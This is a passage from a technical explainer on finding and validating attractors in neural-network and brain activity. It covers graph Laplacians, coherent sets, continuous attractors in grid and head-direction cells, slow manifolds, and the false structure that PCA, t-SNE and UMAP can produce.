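For the two triangles joined by an edge of weight 0.1, the second eigenvalue of L_rw is about 0.031. The walker's corresponding eigenvalue is therefore 0.969, which gives an implied time scale of about 31 steps. The six points have no specified dynamics, so this time scale describes only the walker.

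The equivalence is informative about a network when the edge weights record the network's own transitions. *Dynamical systems and complex networks* (Klus and Djurdjevac Conrad, 2024) builds such a graph for a noisy particle in a landscape with four wells. It divides a square into 16 × 16 boxes, treats each box as a vertex, and weights the edges by the probability of moving between boxes. The graph has four weakly connected clusters, one for each well. A random walk on the graph tends to stay in one cluster for a long time before moving to another, just as the particle tends to stay in one well. Clustering hidden states this way would use the same eigenvector method as before, but on a matrix that depends on the order in which the states were recorded.

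### Coherent sets

Counted transitions between two regions often go more in one direction than the other. For example, if three regions form a circle and a state moves to the next region with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays, the transition matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −0.35 ± 0.78i, and it is unclear which of these are "close to 1". Klus and Trower report that standard spectral clustering typically fails on directed graphs. Adding the matrix to its transpose makes the eigenvalues real but discards the directions of the transitions.

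*Understanding the geometry of transport* (Banisch and Koltai, 2016) looks for coherent sets instead. A coherent pair is a set A at the start and a set B at the end such that nearly all of A moves to B and nearly all of B came from A. For example, A could be a group of hidden states at layer 10 and B a group at layer 20. The sets can lie in different places or even different spaces, and the starting distribution doesn't have to be an equilibrium, so coherent sets are the nearest equivalent of metastable sets for layers with different weights. When the wells of the two-well map shift from layer to layer, the two groups that follow them are coherent.

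To test whether a set is coherent, one moves its points forward in time, perturbs them slightly and moves them back. The set is coherent if most of its points return to it. The perturbation is essential because an invertible map would otherwise return every set to itself. If the dynamics have stretched a set into thin filaments, even a small perturbation pushes many points across the filaments' edges, and those points return outside the set. If the set stays compact, only points near its edge are lost. The analyst chooses the size of the perturbation, though, and this choice affects which sets pass the test.

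With counted transitions, the test becomes another eigenvalue problem. Let S hold the transition probabilities from starting groups to final groups, and let D_μ and D_ν be diagonal matrices of the groups' shares at the start and end. The forward–backward matrix is

F = S D_ν⁻¹ Sᵀ D_μ

and its eigenvalues are real numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose two groups are equally common at layer 10. Of the first, 95% end up in group 1 at layer 20, and of the second, 90% end up in group 2. The second eigenvalue of F is 0.72. Swapping the labels at layer 20 leaves it at 0.72, although the second eigenvalue of S changes from 0.85 to −0.85. This is convenient because there is often no natural way to match groups across layers.

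Klus and Trower tested the approach on a random graph of 400 vertices in four groups, three of which sent most of their edges to a different group. The leading eigenvalues were 1, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.69, followed by a gap, and k-means on the eigenvectors recovered all four groups.

A coherent set is not necessarily an attractor. For example, a map that shifts every state by the same vector keeps compact groups coherent without bringing their members closer together. In a transformer, states at neighbouring layers are often similar anyway, so almost any grouping of states will show some coherence.

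### The lag and the number of transitions

Klus and Djurdjevac Conrad advise against a lag so short that the transitions of interest haven't happened yet, or so long that the relevant patterns have faded. We can use the implied time scale to check the lag. If the next region depends only on the present one, the implied time scale is the same at every lag, because the eigenvalue at a lag of n steps is the nth power of the eigenvalue at one step. In the example with regions A and B, the second eigenvalue is 0.97 at a lag of 1, 0.74 at 10 and 0.05 at 100, and the implied time scale is 33 steps in each case. At a lag of 200 the eigenvalue is 0.002, which is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

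If the estimated time scale keeps rising with the lag, the regions are probably too coarse. For example, a state that has just crossed into a region may be much more likely to leave it than a state deep inside, but the matrix assigns both the same probability of leaving. The usual remedy is smaller regions or a lag long enough for the time scale to level off.

Slow transitions are rare, so a recording may contain few of them. A recording of 1,000 steps would contain only about seven crossings from A to B and seven back, which leaves an error of nearly 40% in each rate. A run of 50 steps that starts in B has a 61% chance of never leaving, and the estimated probability of staying would then be exactly 1, making B look like a permanent attractor. Many short runs can replace a long one if they start from varied states and follow the same rule.

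High-dimensional states make the shortage worse, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension. Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives 1,000 regions in three dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions. Junge and colleagues say the standard approach works well in up to about three dimensions.

One solution is to reduce the dimension and then count transitions. Wehlitz, Pavliotis and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven Reduction of Transfer Operators for Particle Clustering Dynamics*, did this for 1,000 simulated particles that attract each other and form clumps on a ring. They described each moment by the concentration of particles at 256 grid points, used a diffusion map to find a few coordinates, and divided the reduced space into regions. They then estimated transition probabilities from the simulations and used these to find the time scales and metastable arrangements.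 The diffusion map supplied only the geometry, so they didn't have to assume that the density reflected the dynamics. Rare transitions remained a problem because clumps merged during the simulations but never split, so raw counts can't distinguish a very unlikely split from an impossible one.

### Spurious eigenvalues

Dividing the state space into regions can create patterns that the system doesn't have. Junge and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that rotates a circle by about a third of a turn, so that every point nearly returns after three steps. They represent the circle by seven equally spaced points and move each rotated point to its nearest neighbour among the seven. A third of a turn is 2.33 spacings, which rounds to 2, so the points form a cycle of length seven and the approximate cycle of length three is lost. Their own method preserves the three-cycle by spreading each rotated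 point over several nearby points.

Many researchers replace regions with smooth functions of the state, such as its coordinates or kernels centred on data points. They fit a matrix that predicts the value of each function one step later, and use the matrix's eigenvalues. Herwig, Colbrook and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals*, warn that some of these eigenvalues may have no counterpart in the system, and that adding more functions may not remove them.

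The remedy is to test each eigenvalue against the data. An eigenvector of the fitted matrix defines a function g, and if its eigenvalue λ is genuine, g(next state) should equal λ g(present state). The residual is the root-mean-square difference between the two sides over all recorded transitions, with g scaled to have a mean square of 1. For the rule that sends y to 0.8y, the function g(y) = y has λ = 0.8 and a residual of zero. Eigenvalues with a residual above a chosen threshold are discarded.

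Herwig and colleagues tried the check on a circle map whose eigenvalues are known exactly. With 50 functions and 10,000 sample points, the standard method returned several large eigenvalues that the map doesn't have. The residuals were large around the false eigenvalues and small near the leading true ones.

The basic check fails when there are at least as many functions as recorded transitions, because the fit can then be perfect and every candidate has a residual of zero. This could easily happen with hidden states. If the functions are the 4,096 coordinates of a residual stream, 3,000 transitions are too few for the check to reject any candidate.

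Herwig and colleagues developed a version for transfer operators that avoids this problem. It can reject a false eigenvalue, but a small residual doesn't prove that an eigenvalue is genuine. They applied it to 2,500 states of the small molecule alanine dipeptide, each with 30 coordinates. Two eigenvectors with eigenvalues close to 1 passed the check, and clustering them recovered the molecule's known stable shapes.

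Randomness also complicates the check, because the formula for the basic residual assumes a deterministic rule. In the example with regions A and B, the eigenvalue 0.97 is exact, but the residual is √(1 − 0.97²), or about 0.24, because individual transitions scatter around their average. A strict threshold would wrongly reject this eigenvalue, so for text generated by random sampling, the check needs a different threshold or an average over repeated samples from the same state.

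### Counting attractors from separate trajectories

Laplacian methods can also count attractors directly if the trajectories are known to reach them. *Linearization and Identification of Multiple-Attractor Dynamical Systems through Laplacian Eigenmaps* (Fichera and Billard, 2022) presents such a method for demonstrated movements, such as those used to teach robots, with a position and a velocity for each data point. Away from attractors, its kernel gives a heavy weight to two points only if they are close together and their velocities point along the line between them. Successive points on a trajectory meet this condition, but points on neighbouring trajectories generally don't. Near an attractor, the velocity is almost zero and its direction doesn't affect the weight, so close points on different trajectories get a heavy weight too.

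Trajectories therefore join at their ends if they reach the same attractor and stay apart otherwise. The Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue per connected piece, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of attractors. Fichera and Billard report that ordinary spectral clustering, kernel k-means and Gaussian mixtures failed to separate the movements correctly, even when given velocities and the correct number of clusters.

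The method assumes that every trajectory ends at its attractor. If the trajectories stop too early, their ends won't join, and the method will count each trajectory as a separate attractor. In the two-well map, for example, states that start at 0.1 and 2 both approach 1. After ten steps they are at 0.25 and 1.03. Fichera and Billard suggest basing the kernel width on the largest distance between successive points, which is 0.6 here. If the graph links points up to that distance apart, the two trajectories remain separate and the method counts two attractors. After thirty steps the states are at 0.89 and 1.00, the trajectories join, and the method correctly counts one.

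Treating each prompt's path through a transformer's layers as a trajectory could lead to the same error. The paths may be too short to meet, in which case the number of "attractors" would grow with the number of prompts. The method also cannot give a count of zero attractors, because every graph has at least one connected piece.

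## How can a line, ring or other continuous attractor be recognised?

A continuous attractor contains no separate groups, so clustering is the wrong way to look for one. Spectral clustering would cut an evenly covered ring into arcs, but the boundaries would be arbitrary because shifting them all by the same angle gives an equally good division. If each arc were a separate attractor, a state near its edge would move to its centre, but a state on a ring attractor stays where it is.

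A continuous attractor can be recognised by testing whether the network's states lie along a line, ring or surface, and then whether the dynamics keep them there. The graph Laplacian can help identify the shape. Testing the dynamics requires evidence about how the states move, preferably after they have been perturbed.

### The spectra of a ring and a line

Take n points on a ring, with an edge of weight 1 between neighbours. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian are

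2 − 2cos(2πk/n), for k = 0, 1, ..., n − 1

Since k and n − k give the same value, the eigenvalues above zero come in equal pairs, except for the largest one when n is even. The eigenvectors are waves around the ring, with a sine and a cosine for each pair. The two share an eigenvalue because rotating a wave doesn't change how much it varies between neighbours.

Removing one edge turns the ring into a line. The eigenvalues become 2 − 2cos(πk/n), and they are all different. For twelve points, the lowest seven are:

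| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Line | 0 | 0.068 | 0.268 | 0.586 | 1 | 1.482 | 2 |

Neither spectrum has a few tiny eigenvalues followed by a large jump, unlike the spectrum of two weakly connected triangles. The ring's largest jumps are between eigenvalues 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, so the usual rule for choosing the number of clusters would give five or seven. If we choose two clusters instead, we can cut the ring into equal halves in six ways, all with a RatioCut of 0.67, and the eigenvectors with tied eigenvalues give no reason to prefer one cut over another.

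Uneven sampling makes the paired eigenvalues unequal. Halving the weight of one edge in the ring lowers one of the two eigenvalues at 0.268 to 0.229 and leaves the other unchanged. Nearly equal pairs therefore suggest a ring, but a ring with a large gap in the sample can look like a line. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has larger groups of equal eigenvalues. For example, a 12 × 12 grid with opposite sides joined has the eigenvalue 0.268 four times.

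A ring of states that never move has the same paired eigenvalues as a ring attractor.

### Coordinates, dimensions and holes

Laplacian eigenmaps use the non-constant eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the points. Diffusion maps are similar but also shrink each coordinate according to how fast its pattern fades under diffusion. On an evenly sampled ring, the first two coordinates are the cosine and sine of a point's position around the ring, so the points form a circle even if the ring twists through hundreds of dimensions of activation space. Each hidden state's angle on that circle gives its position on the ring.

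On a line, the first spectral coordinate puts the points in order. If that coordinate is cos u, the second is cos 2u, which equals 2cos²u − 1. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which can be mistaken for evidence of a second dimension. Conversely, on a flat strip five times as long as it is wide, the first four coordinates all describe position along the strip, so someone who used only those would miss its width. Smooth curves can also appear in noise, so a plot of these coordinates is weak evidence of a continuous attractor.

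Intrinsic dimension can be estimated by counting the points within a distance r of a typical point. If the number grows in proportion to r^d, the dimension is d. Doubling r doubles the number of neighbours on a line or ring and quadruples it on a surface. In high dimensions, noise can spoil the count. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates puts two noisy copies of the same state about 0.9 apart. On a ring of radius 1, the estimate would then reflect the noise at short distances and the ring's curvature at longer ones. A line and a ring both have dimension 1, so even a reliable estimate could not distinguish them.

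Persistent homology can make that distinction by counting holes. It places a ball around every point and gradually increases the balls' radius. If twelve points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring balls touch and enclose a hole when their radius is 0.26. The hole closes at a radius of 1, when the balls reach the centre. Noise also creates holes, but they usually close soon after they open. A barcode shows each feature as a bar whose length is the range of radii over which the feature lasts. A ring should have one long bar for a connected piece and one for a loop. A torus should have one long bar for a connected piece, two for loops and one for the cavity inside.

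Persistent homology cannot tell a line attractor from a round blob, because neither has loops or cavities. Different shapes can also have the same numbers of holes; for example, a sphere with two separate loops attached has the same barcode pattern as a torus. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* lists the conditions under which the numbers of holes identify a closed surface: the surface must be two-dimensional around every point, have no edges or singularities, and be orientable, which rules out one-sided surfaces.

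The shape may also come from the input. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* notes that periodic inputs, such as the orientation of a visual stimulus, can produce a ring. A language model could likewise arrange the days of the week in a circle without any attractor.

A loop may be a limit cycle, around which the activity keeps moving, rather than a ring attractor, on which it can rest. The order of the states can help distinguish the two. Bruno, Frost and Humphries (2017), in *A spiral attractor network drives rhythmic locomotion*, recorded 120 to 180 neurons at a time from the isolated nervous system of *Aplysia*, a sea slug, as it produced the crawling rhythm. For each moment, they measured how long the activity took to pass close to the same state again. In many of the 30 recordings, these times clustered between 10 and 15 seconds,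 as they would on a repeating orbit. Activity resting on a ring attractor would show no such period. Bruno and colleagues also required the activity to reach the same orbit each time they evoked it, and to return to it after a disturbance.

### A torus and a ring in the brain

Neuroscientists have tested for continuous attractors most thoroughly in the circuits that animals use to navigate. Each grid cell fires when an animal is at any of several places arranged in a hexagonal lattice. Cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation but different positions. If the animal moves by one lattice spacing, the whole module returns to the same state, so its states should form a torus.

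Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, showed that an attractor network could track a rat's position from only the rat's velocity and heading. They simulated a square sheet of 128 × 128 neurons with opposite edges joined to form a torus. Over about 260 metres and 20 minutes, its estimate of the rat's position was off by less than 15 cm. A sheet with unjoined edges could be just as accurate if they tuned it carefully, although its attractor had a different shape. Accurate tracking therefore can't establish that a network's attractor is a torus.

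Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues found the torus in recordings from three rats (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, 2022). They identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each and reduced each module's activity to six principal components. As the rats foraged in an open arena, every module's barcode had the four long bars of a torus. These bars were longer than any bar in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, made by randomly rotating the spike times.

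Comparisons with other conditions are stronger evidence of an attractor than this result alone, which could reflect the rats' movements through the arena. When the rats ran on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, the lattices became distorted, but the torus remained. On average, each cell's preferred position on the torus moved by only 31.5 degrees, compared with 135.8 degrees in shuffled data. The torus also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, when the rats weren't moving through space.

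One module, with only 72 cells, showed no torus in either kind of sleep. Another showed one in slow-wave sleep only after Gardner and colleagues restricted the analysis to 69 cells that fired in bursts. A torus found in a subset after the whole module showed none is weaker evidence, although they had chosen the subset by its firing patterns in the arena.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a one-way projection into the grid cells could also create a torus. They favour an attractor because the torus persisted in conditions that alter the correlations between place cells in the hippocampus, which would not be expected if a one-way projection created it. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a two-dimensional torus in head-fixed mice that could run in only one dimension, on a wheel, which makes it less likely that the torus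 simply copies behaviour. However, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, found that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear, both in real data and in a simple model. Its appearance in a barcode may therefore depend partly on rhythms in the recording.

Head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular way, provide evidence about motion as well as shape. Khona and Fiete count them, along with grid cells, as the most direct evidence of continuous attractors in the brain. In awake, foraging mice, the states of head-direction cells in the thalamus formed a single ring, although the animals' behaviour varied in at least five dimensions. The states lay on essentially the same ring during REM sleep, without any directional input from the world.

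The sleep recordings also provided a test for a few discrete attractors on the ring. If there were any, states would move quickly towards certain angles and spend most of their time there. Instead, all angles were about equally common, and the direction wandered like a random walk. Movements along the ring roughly cancelled out on average, while states off the ring showed a net movement, mostly back towards it.

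That return suggests attraction, but measurement noise could produce some of the same effect. If the true state stays on the ring but a noisy measurement places it outside, the next measurement will probably be closer to the ring, even though the state never left it. A deliberate push avoids this problem because the experimenter knows when it occurred and in which direction.

### Pushing states along and off a line

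If a network has a continuous attractor, a perturbation that moves its state off the attractor should decay, but one that moves it along the attractor should persist. Both would decay if the network had a single point attractor, and both would persist if every state were neutrally stable.

A decision may involve an input that holds the state near a point attractor, a line attractor that adds up the evidence, or two competing attractors. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) note that all three circuits can produce indistinguishable trajectories when they are not perturbed. They simulated each circuit and perturbed it by overriding its hidden variables at random times. A nonlinear model fitted to 40 such trials per circuit recovered the correct pattern of motion for all three. A linear model merged the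 two competing attractors into a single fixed point, so perturbation helps only if the fitted model can represent the true dynamics.

In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) perturbed neural activity in a suspected line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus. Earlier work had linked position along the line to the intensity of an aggressive state. The mice's heads had to be fixed, so they watched other mice fight instead of fighting themselves. Vinograd and colleagues fitted a dynamical model to the recorded activity and found one slow dimension, along the line, and one fast dimension, across it. They then removed the other mice and used light to activate five neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

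In eight mice, experimenters activated neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension. Each pulse moved the state further along the line, and much of that movement lasted until the next pulse. The effect levelled off after the third pulse, which suggests that the line has an end. In seven mice, the experimenters activated neurons that contributed to the fast dimension. The state left the line during each pulse and then returned to about where it had been.

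They also combined the two pushes, first moving the state along the line and then pushing it off. The state returned to its new position on the line, whereas a single point attractor would have drawn it back to its original position. Activating randomly chosen neurons did not move the state in either dimension.

Neurons that the light hadn't targeted also accumulated the pulses, which suggests that slow individual neurons don't explain the persistence. Across the eight mice, activity along the line decayed more slowly in animals whose slow-dimension neurons were more strongly coupled (r² = 0.87). This supports a network explanation, although eight animals are few for a correlation. Vinograd and colleagues call the line attractor approximate because the activity did decay between pulses.

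Pushes can also help to locate the circuit that generates the attractor. A region that only reads out an attractor elsewhere may show the same ring or line. Khona and Fiete point out that if the shift caused by a push along the attractor persists, the pushed region must either generate the dynamics or feed into the circuit that does.

Finding several stable states is not enough to establish a line attractor. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* found that monkeys' brain activity at the start of each trial behaved like a point attractor. The paper says this is compatible with a line attractor but does not demonstrate one, because that would require knowing the dynamics throughout the region that the points occupy.

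### Slow manifolds

Exact continuous attractors are fragile. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two neurons that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every point between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a fixed point. A displacement off this line changes the sum x₁ + x₂, which returns to 1 with an eigenvalue of −2. A displacement along the line changes the difference x₁ − x₂, which has an eigenvalue of 0 and so never recovers. (In continuous time, the boundary between shrinking and growing is 0 instead of 1.)

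Changing the strength of the inhibition by 1% in either direction destroys the continuous attractor. If the inhibition is 1% weaker, each neuron receives an input of 1 minus 0.99 times the other's activity. The eigenvalue of the difference between their activities becomes −0.01, and all states drift towards a single fixed point in the middle. If the inhibition is 1% stronger, the eigenvalue becomes +0.01, and states drift to one end or the other.

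Over short periods, though, the difference changes little. If it starts at 0.6, then after 10 units of time it is 0.54 with the weaker inhibition and 0.66 with the stronger. By then, a displacement off the line has almost completely vanished. The line has become a slow manifold, which means that states still move onto it quickly but drift slowly along it.

Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem of Fenichel to show that if a bounded continuous attractor pulls in nearby states strongly enough, a sufficiently small, smooth change to the dynamics leaves an attracting manifold of the same shape close by. A ring then becomes either a limit cycle or a ring of alternating stable and unstable fixed points. When Ságodi and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's compass, the ring of fixed points broke up into between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points.

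The maximum speed along the manifold limits how much a memory can degrade. After time t, the average distance between the stored and current states is at most t times that speed. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports maximum speeds of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ in a recurrent network trained to remember a location. At 10⁻³, the average error after 100 units of time is at most 0.1. The maximum speed also measures how far the network is from having an exact continuous attractor, because a change to the dynamics no larger than that speed would stop the drift.

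Training also tends to produce slow manifolds. Ságodi and colleagues trained several types of recurrent network to remember a direction or to track one while turning. The trained networks had slow manifolds that matched the circular variable, most often a ring with separate fixed points on it. Along these rings, the largest eigenvalue stayed near zero and the next was clearly lower, so states returned to the ring much faster than they drifted along it. In the tracking task, networks with similar errors after the 256 steps used in training could have very different errors later. States eventually drifted to the stable fixed points, so networks with fewer of them generally made larger long-term errors.

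The length of a recording can determine whether researchers see a continuous attractor or a set of discrete ones. On a ring with eight stable points and slow drift toward them, states that start at random angles first settle all around the ring, and the Laplacian's eigenvalues come in near-equal pairs. Much later, the same states form eight tight clusters. If the network finishes its computation before the states drift far, a ring better describes how it holds its memory.

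## What makes attractors appear where there are none?

Loops, rings and clusters of hidden states can come from the method of analysis or the choice of inputs, even when the network has no attractor. Researchers usually reduce the number of dimensions, then plot or cluster the result, and any stage can introduce an artefact. Most artefacts leave signs that help identify them.

### Waves and loops from principal component analysis

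PCA can produce waves from data that contains no oscillation. Shinn (2023) called these phantom oscillations. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) attributes them to smoothness and small shifts in time, both common in recordings. Smooth signals consist mostly of low frequencies, so their directions of greatest variance are slow waves. Very different datasets can therefore have similar principal components.

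*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of shifts. Suppose every neuron follows the same bump of activity z(t), but neuron i has strength a_i and runs early by a small time τ_i. Its activity is then

a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

One component would describe all the neurons if their responses were not shifted in time, but the shifts make PCA find a second component shaped like the derivative of the bump, with one peak and one trough. If the bump is Gaussian and the standard deviation of the shifts is half that of the bump, the first three components account for about 90%, 9% and 1% of the variance. The first two components are both zero before and after the bump, so plotting one against the other gives a closed loop that looks like one turn of a limit cycle. The same could happen in a transformer if different coordinates respond to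 the same word at slightly different layers. If shifts caused the loop, aligning the responses in time will shrink it.

Random walks produce waves without any shared signal. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied the rule x(t) = x(t−1) + ξ(t), where each step ξ(t) is an independent random vector with mean zero. If there are far more dimensions than steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to each other. The squared distance between two states is then proportional to the number of steps between them, whichever walk they come from, so all such walks have nearly the same PCA plot. In a walk of n steps, the position along component k follows cos(πkt/n), and the component's share of the variance is

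6/(π²k²)

This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The path looks low-dimensional although every step goes in a new direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the predicted curves very closely.

These curves can easily suggest an attractor. The first component plotted against the second gives an arch, and the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop. All the cosines flatten out at the end of the walk, so the path seems to slow down as if approaching a fixed point. Along the first component, the path moves about six times as far in the middle tenth of the walk as in the last tenth, although the steps don't get shorter. A path through 32 layers of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has far more dimensions than steps, so it would show an arch even if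 each layer just added a random vector.

One way to recognise a random walk is to repeat PCA on the first half of the path. If the path is a random walk, the first half will also produce a complete arch, with the turning point now in the middle of that half. If the turning point marks a real event, it should stay at the same step.

Researchers have found these curves when studying how networks train. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes a 2016 conference paper that applied PCA to a network's parameters during training and found oscillations that were hard to explain. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that turning points in such plots may be meaningless and need independent support. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* recommends treating a random walk as the null hypothesis for any ordered data with memory. A comment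 on that post points out that the turning point can still be informative, because when a process develops in stages, the turning point tends to line up with the midpoint of that development. An arch is therefore compatible with both a random walk and real change.

Noise can also make a point attractor look like a surface. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein add a pull towards the origin, so that x(t) = (1 − α)x(t−1) + ξ(t). Every state would converge to the origin without the noise ξ(t), but if the noise steps have an average squared length of 1, the distance from the origin settles near 1/√(α(2 − α)). For α = 0.1 this is about 2.3, and in 10,000 dimensions it typically varies by less than 1%. The recorded states therefore form a thin shell, which someone might mistake for a spherical attractor, and none of them comes near the true attractor at its centre. If the experimenter controls the noise,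 switching it off will show whether the states stay on the shell or converge to a point.

### When the waves are real

A circle in a PCA plot requires two components with the same frequency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows this in networks that learned modular addition. Two components with frequency 8 formed a circle, while components with frequencies 35 and 8 formed a more complicated curve. A Fourier transform of each component shows whether their frequencies match. A random walk has only one component at each frequency, so no two of its components form a circle.

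Even a true circle may come from the data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives wave-shaped PCA coordinates from symmetries in how words occur. For example, if the number of times two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, representations based on these counts can form a ring.

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Each number had its own learned vector, and PCA showed these vectors arranged in a helix. The researchers had to consider whether this pattern was a phantom oscillation.

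They gave two arguments that the patterns were meaningful. First, they set all but the first few components to zero and ran the rest of the network, which recovered most of its performance. This shows that the components carry information the network uses, but it is weak evidence that the waves themselves matter. The first component of a random walk also puts all the points in order, so it could preserve much of the information.

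Their second argument was that the components had more structure than noise would produce, because the third component separated even proton numbers from odd ones. Smoothness can't explain this, since a pattern that alternates at every step is as rough as possible. In a random walk of 118 steps, one for each proton number, such a pattern would have less than 1/5000 of the first component's variance.

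Later experiments in the same paper provide stronger evidence. The helix appeared when the network learned to predict binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart, but not in networks trained on other properties with the same input numbers. Kitouni and colleagues also found that stretching the helix shifted the predictions by a constant. The helix therefore affects the network's output, although it is a fixed arrangement of input vectors and not an attractor.

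### Rings that look like clusters

PCA can make a ring look like two clusters by showing it edge-on. In that view, if points cover a circle evenly, 29% appear in the outer tenth of its width (a twentieth at each end) and only 6% in the middle tenth. PCA will show this view if an unrelated direction has more variance than one of the ring's two directions. Checking the next few components may reveal the missing direction.

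*Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) reanalysed nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth. In an earlier PCA plot, the points seemed to cluster in the lower half, and the first two components accounted for about 95% of the variance. Marchetti instead found a ring using cosine distance, both with t-SNE and with persistent homology, where the loop opened at a distance of 0.15 and closed at 0.79. The evidence was weaker with Euclidean distance, because t-SNE showed no ring and the corresponding loop opened at 1.57 and closed at 1.89.

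Cosine distance could itself explain the ring. If two components contain 95% of the variance, the points lie close to a plane. Cosine distance ignores each point's length, so it effectively moves every point in that plane onto a circle. Even a shapeless cloud centred on the origin would become a ring. The high explained variance therefore doesn't establish that either the clusters or the ring are real. The same problem could affect normalised hidden states. To check for it, it helps to run the analysis on a Gaussian cloud with the same variances and see whether a ring appears.

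PCA may also miss an attractor and show noise instead. *Unsupervised Discovery of Temporal Structure in Noisy Data with Dynamical Components Analysis* (2019) demonstrates this by embedding the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three variables, in 30 dimensions and adding noise that is stronger in some directions than others. When the noise had more variance than the dynamics, PCA mainly extracted the noise. The resulting components were low-dimensional but contained little information about how the system moved.

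### Islands in t-SNE and UMAP plots

Researchers often use t-SNE or UMAP to draw hidden states in two dimensions. t-SNE turns distances into affinities with a Gaussian kernel, adjusting the width so that each point has about the same effective number of neighbours, known as the perplexity. It then places the points on a plane so that their affinities there match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP builds a graph of nearest neighbours, pulls linked points together and pushes other points apart. Both methods preserve local neighbourhoods better than large distances, so the gaps between groups in a plot are unreliable.

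*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that t-SNE can draw barely separated groups as distinct clusters. Adding a constant to all the squared distances multiplies all of a point's Gaussian weights by the same factor. The factor cancels when t-SNE normalises the weights, so the plot doesn't change.

For example, suppose points in the same group are 10 apart and points in different groups are 10.2 apart. Subtracting 99 from every squared distance gives a second dataset, in which these distances are 1 and about 2.24. t-SNE has the same solutions for both datasets. The silhouette score compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group, where 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. It is 0.02 for the first dataset and 0.55 for the second.

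Bergam and colleagues prove that for every clustered dataset, another dataset with arbitrarily weak clusters produces the same t-SNE plot. They also prove that nearly equidistant points can produce any plot that t-SNE can produce. When they changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most about 1%, the plots looked completely different. UMAP was also very unstable on these points. Distances between hidden states can be nearly equal too. Comparing the distances within and between groups before reducing the dimension can reveal the problem.

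The same property can be useful, though. Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE plots still showed two Gaussian clusters when the data had 4,000 dimensions, where noise makes all the distances between points similar. A plot can therefore suggest real groups, but it doesn't show how separate they are.

t-SNE can also hide the states that would be most useful for recognising an attractor. In financial data with 5,000 ordinary users and 50 fraudulent ones, PCA mostly kept the fraudulent users separate, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. It could similarly draw distant hidden states inside a cluster, which would make it seem as though they had already converged. Conversely, adding one point at the average of 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions destroyed the clusters in the t-SNE plot. The added point had become the nearest neighbour of most of the others. UMAP was less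 sensitive to a single point, but several could change its clusters substantially.

UMAP can break a continuous shape into islands if the sample has small gaps. For example, suppose UMAP links each point to its 15 nearest neighbours, and the points come from 1,000 evenly spaced positions on a ring. If the sample has a gap more than 15 spacings wide, no links cross it, because the points at its edges have all their nearest neighbours on their own side. Five gaps, each covering 2% of the ring, would cut the graph into five pieces. UMAP would probably draw five islands, even though the remaining points cover 90% of the ring. With 50 neighbours per point, links would cross these gaps.

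*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used this dependence on the number of neighbours as a check. It varied the number from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear across the whole range. This removes many false islands, but it may also discard small groups that are real.

Dimensionality reduction can distort the clusters found afterwards. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) compared clustering the activations of a network that decodes radio signals with and without first using UMAP to reduce them to five dimensions. With UMAP, the algorithm found 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without it, the algorithm found 139, some of which corresponded to very strong or very weak signals. The paper suggests that UMAP may have split a continuous space into separate pieces. This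 is plausible, but nobody knows the true number of groups, so the smaller count isn't necessarily correct.

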